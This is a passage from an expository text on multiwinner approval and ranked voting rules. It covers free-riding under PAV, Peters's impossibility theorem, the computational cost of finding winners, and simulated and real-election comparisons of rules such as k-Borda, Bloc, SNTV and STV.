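PAV is the same rule as approval voting when there is one seat, but it invites misreporting when there are more. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, gives an example with three seats and five voters. With the candidates renamed, three voters approve p, q and r, and two approve p, q and s. PAV elects {p, q, r} with 8.5 points, compared with about 8.17 for {p, q, s}. Now suppose one of the last two voters approves only s:

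| Committee | Score with honest ballots | Score after one voter drops p and q |
|---|---|---|
| {p, q, r} | 8.5 | 7 |
| {p, q, s} | 8.17 | 7.33 |

The voter now gets all three of their favourites instead of two. An honest ballot would give s only 1/3 of a point, because s would be the voter's third approved member. Once the voter drops p and q, their ballot gives s a full point, and the other voters still elect p and q. This is called free-riding, and Phragmén described the same effect for a whole party in his complaint about consensus candidates.

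Free-riding can backfire if too many voters try it. If the last two voters both approve only s, the committees {p, q, s}, {p, r, s} and {q, r, s} tie with 6.5 points each. The tie-break may then elect r, whom neither voter approves, instead of p or q.

### Peters's impossibility theorem

Approval voting is immune to free-riding but not proportional, while PAV is proportional but not immune. Peters asked whether some other rule could be both, and proved that none can, even under very weak versions of the two requirements. The theorem concerns rules for approval ballots that always return exactly one committee. It applies when there are at least three seats, the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats, and there are more candidates than seats. No such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

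- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no name in common. If at least n/k voters approve only c, then c wins a seat.
- **Strategyproofness.** No voter can drop names from an honest ballot and thereby keep all the approved members they would otherwise have had and gain at least one more.
- **Weak efficiency.** If at least k candidates have approvals, nobody without an approval wins a seat.

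Peters added weak efficiency in 2020, after readers found a gap in one step of the original proof.

The proof centers on an election with three voters, three seats and four candidates. A computer found the argument by translating the conditions into a formula in propositional logic and showing that nothing satisfies it. Checking every rule would have been infeasible, since there are 2,744 possible sets of ballots and 4 to the power 2,744 possible rules. Peters then extracted a proof short enough for people to check.

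The argument is even shorter if we assume the rule treats all voters alike. The table below lists five elections and the committee the rule must choose in each.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | r | s | p, r, s |
| q | p, r | s | q, r, s |
| q | p | r, s | p, q, s |
| q | p, s | r | p, q, r |
| p, q | s | r | q, r, s |

In the first row, proportionality gives seats to r and s. Either p or q takes the third, and since the two names are interchangeable, suppose it is p. To reach the second row, first let voter 2 approve both p and r. The committee must still be {p, r, s}. Candidate s keeps the seat because strategyproofness extends the proportionality condition to this case, where s is voter 3's only approved candidate and no other voter approves s. If p or r were missing, voter 2 could get both by dropping p and returning to the first row. Now let voter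 1 drop p. Proportionality gives seats to q and s. If p also won, voter 1 would have gained q without losing p by dropping p from the ballot, so the third seat must go to r.

Each later row follows in the same way, since a candidate who wins from a ballot with two names must lose in the next row. The last row has the same three ballots as the first, held by different voters, but q wins instead of p. This is a contradiction if the rule treats voters alike. Peters does not assume this, and continues for three more rows until every voter has their original ballot back.

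The result extends to larger elections by copying the voters, adding candidates nobody approves, and adding seats, each with one new voter and one new candidate.

The impossibility depends on the numbers of seats and voters. With one seat, approval voting satisfies all three requirements, because proportionality requires only that a candidate win if every voter approves that candidate alone. With two seats and an odd number of voters, approval voting even satisfies justified representation. With two seats, an even number of voters and at least four candidates, Peters proves another impossibility by extending proportionality to larger parties and ruling out every kind of profitable misreport.

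If the number of voters n is not a multiple of the number of seats k, a computer search finds rules that satisfy the original conditions in small elections, and Peters leaves open whether they exist in large ones. A stronger version of proportionality requires a candidate c to win whenever more than n/(k+1) voters approve only c, whatever the other ballots look like. No rule satisfies this version together with the other original conditions for three or more seats once there are at least k² voters and more candidates than seats.

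The theorem shows that a proportional rule must sometimes reward misreporting, but not how often. Lackner and Skowron measured how often at least one voter could gain by misreporting, and found that rules closer to approval voting were less manipulable than proportional ones, while rules that favour small groups were the most manipulable. They also cite experiments in which people using approval voting relied on rules of thumb that sometimes worked against them, so a voter who could gain may not know how.

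### What a free-rider needs to know

In the five-voter example, the free-rider needs to know that the others will elect p and q. Sinay and Gonen (2026), in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, work out how many ballots a cautious voter must know. They call a misreport safe if it never makes the voter lose an approved member, whatever the unknown ballots contain, and they ask when a voter has a safe misreport that sometimes helps.

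Under PAV, a voter who knows ⌈n/k⌉ of the other ballots can sometimes safely leave a candidate they like off their own. If all the known ballots approve only p, then p is certain to win a seat, and a voter who likes p and q can safely approve q alone. Leaving p off can get q elected when q is in a close race for the last seat. If the voter knows only ⌊n/(k+1)⌋ − 1 ballots, dropping a candidate is never safe, because some combination of the unknown ballots would elect that candidate only with the voter's support.

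For 1,000 voters and ten seats, these thresholds are 100 and 89 ballots. A voter needs to know fewer ballots as the committee grows, so someone with good information about a tenth of the voters may be able to free-ride safely in electing a committee of ten. However, a hundred known ballots spread over many candidates may not secure a seat for any of them.

Sinay and Gonen propose a family of Thiele methods that give up some proportionality in exchange for more resistance to free-riding. A voter's j-th approved member counts for d/(j+d−1) points, where d is at least 1. With d = 1 this is PAV, and as d grows the weights approach those of approval voting. The rule guarantees representation only to groups d times as large as PAV requires: if dn/k voters approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves a committee member. Dropping a name is never safe for a voter who knows at most dn/(k+2d−1)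 other ballots, rounded down, minus one. For 1,000 voters and ten seats, this gives:

| d | First three weights | Group size that guarantees representation | Known ballots with which dropping a name is never safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 100 | 89 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 200 | 152 |
| 5 | 1, 5/6, 5/7 | 500 | 262 |
| 10 | 1, 10/11, 5/6 | 1,000 | 343 |

In the example with five voters, one supporter of s can get s elected instead of r under PAV by dropping p and q from the ballot. This fails when d is 3, because r gains 1.8 points from three voters, while s gains only 1.6 even then.

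The rules seem to give up a lot of proportionality for a small gain in resistance to free-riding. Doubling the size a group needs to be sure of a representative adds only 63 ballots to the number a voter can know and still be unable to free-ride safely. By d = 10, the guarantee applies only when support is unanimous. As d grows further, the resistance bound approaches half of the electorate, which Sinay and Gonen conjecture is the most that any reasonable rule other than approval voting can achieve. With one seat, this trade-off disappears because every rule in the family induces approval voting.

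### Computing the winners

For one seat, Borda, plurality and approval voting require only one total per candidate. For several seats, k-Borda, SNTV, Bloc and approval voting also require only one total per candidate, and the totals are then sorted. PAV scores committees rather than candidates, and with m candidates and k seats there are roughly m^k/k! committees.

A method could in principle find the best committee without checking every possible one, but finding it under PAV is NP-hard. A method that always did so in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the election's size could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve that quickly.

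Finding a winning committee under PAV is NP-hard, as an example with towns and roads shows. Suppose exactly three roads meet at every town. Let the towns be the candidates, and let each road be a voter who approves the towns at its two ends. Any k towns have 3k approvals in total, so all committees of size k tie under approval voting. Under PAV, a road with both ends on the committee contributes 1.5 points instead of 2. A committee therefore scores 3k only if no road joins two of its towns, and deciding whether k such towns exist is NP-hard. Lackner and Skowron report that winning committees are also NP-hard to find under every Thiele method whose weights never increase from one member to the next and decrease at least once.

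NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Lackner and Skowron warn against treating it as a reason to avoid a rule. Standard optimisation software can compute PAV using a yes-or-no variable for each candidate. For each voter and each number j up to k, it also needs a variable worth 1/j points that indicates whether the voter has at least j approved members on the committee. There are also fast exact methods for special cases, such as when the candidates can be placed in a line so that every voter approves consecutive candidates, as might happen on a left-right spectrum.

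Sequential PAV is much quicker, and its score cannot be too far below the best. Suppose the best committee is S points ahead of the committee built so far. Adding all k members of the best committee would close this gap, so at least one of them must close 1/k of it alone, since a candidate never adds more later than they would add now. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the committee has at least

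1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of the best possible score. This is 100 per cent for one seat, 75 per cent for two and about 65 per cent for ten, and it never falls below 63 per cent. In the running election, sequential top-2 PAV does much better than the guarantee, with 12.5 points out of 13.

A more elaborate method always achieves at least 79.65 per cent of the best PAV score. Lackner and Skowron note that no fast method can guarantee more unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution. They also doubt that this method would make a good voting rule, because nothing suggests that it has properties such as keeping earlier winners. Nor does a high score ensure proportional results, since sequential PAV fails justified representation.

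If the aim is extended justified representation (EJR) rather than the highest score, a simple search by swaps is enough. The earlier proof that PAV satisfies EJR shows that any committee that violates it can gain at least

n/k − n/(k+1) = n/(k(k+1))

points by exchanging one member for an outsider. So we can start with any committee and keep making swaps that gain at least this much. When none remains, the committee satisfies EJR. The search cannot take long, because no committee scores more than n × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k). With ten seats, it ends after at most 322 swaps, however many voters there are. With 30 candidates there are 200 possible swaps to check each time, so the whole search takes fewer than 65,000 comparisons, while an exhaustive search must score 30 million committees.

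The result can depend on the starting committee and the order in which we try swaps, so an election organiser would have to fix both in advance. The shortcut also changes the rule for one seat. With 13 voters and k = 1, a swap must gain at least 6.5 approvals. If the voters in the running election approve their top two candidates, x has eight approvals and y has two, so a search that starts at y elects y. If the search continued until no swap improved the score, it would elect x, as approval voting does, but the limit on the number of swaps would no longer apply. Sequential PAV avoids this problem because it first picks the candidate with the most approvals.

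## How far the rules differ in simulated and real elections

Constructed examples show that rules with the same single winner can elect different committees, but not how often this happens. Researchers have studied the frequency using exact calculations, computer simulations and recounts of real ballots. All three require assumptions about voters, which can affect the results as much as the choice of rule does.

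### How often two rules agree

Diss and colleagues calculated exact probabilities for four candidates and a very large electorate. They assumed that every division of the electorate among the 24 possible rankings is equally likely. Under this assumption, known as the impartial anonymous culture, voters agree somewhat more than they would if each picked a ranking at random. With two voters and three candidates, for example, there are 21 possible tallies, and both voters submit the same ranking in six of them, so they agree with probability 2/7. If each picked a ranking independently at random, they would agree with probability 1/6.

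The condition that two rules both elect {p, q} comes down to a list of linear inequalities in the shares of the 24 rankings. Its probability is the volume of the region where they all hold, divided by the volume of the region of all possible shares. For some pairs of rules, the chance of electing the same committee is:

| Pair of rules | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV and Bloc | 100% | 40% | 38% |
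| k-Borda and Borda Chamberlin–Courant | 100% | 57% | 58% |
| k-Borda and Bloc | 68% | 69% | 74% |
| SNTV and Borda Chamberlin–Courant | 68% | 72% | 100% |

SNTV and Bloc both become plurality when there is one seat, but with two seats they choose different committees more than half the time. Two committees of two picked at random from four candidates would match 17 per cent of the time. SNTV and Chamberlin–Courant induce different single-winner rules, yet they agree on most committees of two and on every committee of three. A committee of three leaves out one of the four candidates, which lowers its Chamberlin–Courant score by one Borda point for each voter who ranks that candidate first. So both rules leave out the candidate with the fewest first places.

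The volumes become too hard to compute with more candidates, so Diss and colleagues simulated a million elections for each larger case. With six candidates and three seats, SNTV and Bloc elect the same committee in only 16 per cent of elections.

These calculations do not cover PAV, but *What Voting Rules Actually Do* includes top-k PAV in simulated elections with 50 voters and up to seven candidates. It measures the difference between two committees from 0 (identical) to 1 (as few shared members as possible). With seven candidates and three seats, replacing one member counts as 1/3. Averaged over committees of one to six members, k-Borda differs from both Bloc and top-k PAV by about 0.25, and SNTV differs from top-k PAV by 0.43. Top-k PAV and Bloc differ by only 0.065.

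That last figure is so small partly because it includes two committee sizes at which the harmonic weights make no difference. With one seat, Bloc and top-k PAV are both plurality. With six seats and seven candidates, each voter approves everyone except their last choice, so every voter has at least five approved members on the committee, and a sixth if their last choice is left out. That sixth member adds one point under Bloc and 1/6 under PAV, so under both rules the best committee leaves out the candidate with the most last places. At the other four sizes, the average difference is about 0.1.

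### Finding the Condorcet set

If the aim is to elect the strongest individuals, a natural test is whether a rule finds the Condorcet set, in which every member beats every outsider head to head. Diss and colleagues report how often each rule elects this set when it exists, again for four candidates:

| Rule | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 87% | 86% | 87% |
| Bloc | 74% | 75% | 74% |
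| Borda Chamberlin–Courant | 87% | 56% | 55% |
| SNTV | 74% | 54% | 55% |

With one seat there are only two figures, one for Borda and one for plurality. k-Borda does as well with three seats as with one because a Condorcet set of three leaves out only the Condorcet loser. Reversing every ballot turns that candidate into the Condorcet winner and reverses the Borda order. Under the model, the reversed election is as likely as the original.

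k-Borda also rarely elects a Condorcet loser. With two seats, it does so in 0.4 per cent of the elections that have one, compared with 4 per cent for Bloc, 13 per cent for Chamberlin–Courant and 15 per cent for SNTV.

In the running election, k-Borda elects {b, x} instead of the Condorcet set for two seats, {a, b}. In the simulations with five candidates and two seats, k-Borda elects the Condorcet set 83 per cent of the time and SNTV 45 per cent.

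These results favour k-Borda for choosing a shortlist, but not for electing a parliament. In the earlier election between parties of 18 and 12 voters, the Condorcet set for three seats consists of the larger party's three candidates, so any rule that gives the smaller party a seat fails the test. The exact probabilities also do not describe any particular electorate, because they assume that voters are spread evenly over all possible divisions, and real voters have no reason to be. But the ranking of the rules does not depend entirely on this assumption. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* uses many other models of voters, and k-Borda again misses the Condorcet set least often.

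### Counting broken axioms

An axiom that a rule can violate in theory may still hold in nearly every election. To measure how often rules violate axioms, *What Voting Rules Actually Do* generates elections with 16 models of voters and a mixture of them all. Some models rank the candidates at random, and one gives all voters the same ranking. Others place voters and candidates at points in space and rank the candidates by their distance from each voter. For each model and each combination of seats and candidates, the study tests the rules on 25,000 elections against 13 axioms, seven about individual merit and six about diversity or proportionality.

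The violation rates for seven candidates, averaged over all models and committee sizes, include the following:

| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet set | Solid coalitions | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% | under 0.1% |
| Bloc | 3.9% | 25.4% | 8.0% | under 0.1% |
| Top-k PAV | 4.3% | 30.8% | 8.8% | 0 |
| STV | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0 | under 0.1% |
| SNTV | 9.9% | 61.9% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
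| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% | 12.5% |

In the simulations, k-Borda violates proportionality for solid coalitions half as often as top-k PAV. According to the study, individually popular candidates also tend to form committees that represent voters well. That may be true of these simulated voters, but the figures are weak evidence that k-Borda is a proportional rule.

One reason is that the proportionality axioms rarely rule out a committee in these elections. Even a random committee satisfies extended justified representation (EJR) seven times out of eight. With seven candidates and four or more seats, justified representation always holds, because each voter then approves at least four candidates and any committee of at least four must include one of them. The models also contain no parties, so they seldom produce the divided electorates in which k-Borda gives every seat to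 the majority.

The average over 13 axioms is even harder to interpret, because several axioms overlap. In the running election, k-Borda leaves a off the committee of two, and this one omission violates five axioms: the requirement that a majority's first choice get a seat, the Condorcet set axiom, proportionality for solid coalitions, a special case of that axiom for single candidates, and local stability. An average that weights the axioms equally therefore counts the same omission five times.

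The study also checks 56 sets of real rankings with five to seven candidates. STV and k-Borda do about equally well on these:

| Rule | Five candidates | Six candidates | Seven candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| STV | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Bloc | 3.8% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Top-k PAV | 4.4% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

So k-Borda's clear lead over STV in the simulations depends on the simulated voters. The results of the study's neural networks, which were trained to choose committees with as few violations as possible, also depend on the voters. With seven candidates, the networks' average violation rate was 1.7 per cent in simulated elections, lower than any established rule's, but 10.2 per cent in real ones.

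A computer search for better scoring vectors had more modest results. For three seats and seven candidates, it found the vector (1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08, 0), which had an average violation rate of 1.8 per cent on one mixture of voter models, compared with 2.2 per cent for Borda. The largest drop in score comes right after third place, so this vector is a compromise between Borda and 3-approval.

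### Seats and points in simulated party elections

Boratyn and Stolicki include political parties, which most simulations leave out. In their main models, each party has a random position on a line or in a square, and its candidates cluster around that position. Voters are spread evenly over the same space and rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. A random shift in each district makes its voters somewhat alike.

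The simulations have three to ten parties and one to 24 seats per district. Each district has 1,024 voters, and every party nominates as many candidates as there are seats, so with ten parties and 24 seats each voter ranks 240 candidates. Boratyn and Stolicki ran every combination of party and seat numbers 256 times, each time with enough districts to fill at least 128 seats.

A ranking does not name a party, so there are no vote shares to compare with the seats. Boratyn and Stolicki instead use each party's share of all the points that voters give to candidates under the rule's own scoring vector. If a party has a share v of the points and a share s of the seats, it contributes

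v × ln(v/s)

to the total deviation, which is zero when every party's two shares are equal.

k-Borda was usually the least proportional of the six rules. It favoured large parties, and adding seats to the districts did not help. Bloc had the same bias to a lesser degree. Top-k PAV was usually the most proportional, showed no significant bias and improved as the number of seats grew.

The other three rules depended more on the setting. With few parties, harmonic Borda could be less proportional than Bloc, though still more proportional than k-Borda. SNTV did well up to a certain district size, but gave small parties too many seats in larger districts. Chamberlin–Courant came close to top-k PAV when there were many parties, but could become much less proportional in large districts. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this error. Its introduction describes a bias towards small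 parties, while its discussion describes a growing concentration of seats.

With one seat per district, the six rules reduce to plurality and Borda, so any difference in their results comes from the scoring vector alone.

Comparisons between rules with different vectors need care, because the benchmark changes along with the rule. Boratyn and Stolicki give an example with ten voters, three seats and two parties of two candidates each. Six voters rank the larger party's candidates first and second, and four do the same for the smaller party's. All six rules give the larger party two of the three seats, but its share of the points depends on the vector:

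| Scoring vector | Larger party's share of points | Its share of seats | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60% | 66.7% | 6.7 |
| Borda | 56.7% | 66.7% | 10 |
| 3-approval | 53.3% | 66.7% | 13.3 |

The same division of seats looks twice as disproportionate for Bloc as for SNTV.

The Borda benchmark is a problem because every ballot gives points to parties the voter dislikes. Suppose two parties have three candidates each, and all voters rank the same party's candidates above the other's. The preferred party gets 12 of the 15 points on each ballot, or 80 per cent. If it wins all three seats, as it surely should, this is measured as a bias towards the larger party. Part of k-Borda's measured bias must therefore come from the benchmark rather than the rule.

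The benchmark does not depend on the weights, so comparisons between rules with the same vector avoid this problem. Bloc and top-k PAV differ only in their weights, so top-k PAV's better results are good evidence that harmonic weights make a committee more proportional. Boratyn and Stolicki also point out that a single vector could serve as the benchmark for every rule, including STV.

Another weakness is the assumption that every party nominates a full slate. Under SNTV, a party with too many candidates risks splitting its first-place votes so thinly that no candidate of its own wins. A real party would have good reason to nominate fewer, which could change SNTV's results considerably.

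### Spoilers and clones on Scottish ballots

Real parties do behave differently. No party nominated as many candidates as there were seats in the 999 Scottish local elections, nearly all for three or four seats, that Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2026) recounted in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*. They looked for spoilers, which are losing candidates whose removal from every ballot would change who wins.

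Scotland uses STV, and voters may rank as few candidates as they like. Bloc and SNTV can count such short ballots with little difficulty, but Borda needs a way to score the candidates a voter does not list. Brubach and colleagues try an optimistic version of Borda, which gives each unlisted candidate the points for the next free place, and a pessimistic version, which gives them none. With seven candidates, a voter who lists only p gives p six points in both versions, and gives each of the others five points in the optimistic version and none in the pessimistic one.

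| Rule | Elections with a spoiler | Elections in which a clone could help a loser win |
|---|---|---|
| k-Borda, optimistic | 165 | 770 |
| k-Borda, pessimistic | 44 | 223 |
| Bloc | 66 | 302 |
| SNTV | 105 | 0 |
| Scottish STV | 49 | 0 |

Whether k-Borda looks better or worse than Bloc depends entirely on how it scores short ballots. The two versions of k-Borda also produce different kinds of spoiler. Suppose there are seven candidates and a voter lists p and then s. In the optimistic version, p gets six points and an unlisted rival r gets four. If s withdraws, p gets five and r still gets four, so having s in the race doubles p's lead over r on this ballot.

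In the pessimistic version, a candidate like s is more likely to take points from a similar candidate. If one voter lists s and then p, and another lists only r, p gets five points and r gets six. Without s, they get five each. The Scottish results fit this pattern. Under the optimistic version, in 94 per cent of the cases where a spoiler changed one winner, most of the spoiler's first-place supporters preferred the candidate who gained. Under the pessimistic version, this was true in only 26 per cent of such cases.

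The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which Brubach and colleagues added a clone directly below an existing candidate on every ballot that listed the candidate. At least one losing candidate could win a seat this way in 77 per cent of the elections under optimistic k-Borda, and in more than a fifth under the pessimistic version. Borda's weakness to inferior clones, shown in the earlier examples, therefore also arises in these elections.

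Under k-Borda, at least one winner's clone could also take a seat in 895 elections with the optimistic version and 841 with the pessimistic one. This was possible in 937 elections under Bloc and 191 under Scottish STV, a point in STV's favour for a local council.

Brubach and colleagues did not test PAV, so the Scottish data cannot be used to compare it with k-Borda. They also warn that voters and parties were acting under STV and would probably act differently under a rule that favours majorities. Under k-Borda, parties could gain from nominating clones of their losing candidates, which Scottish parties had no reason to do under STV, so the recounts probably understate how much clones would affect k-Borda's results.
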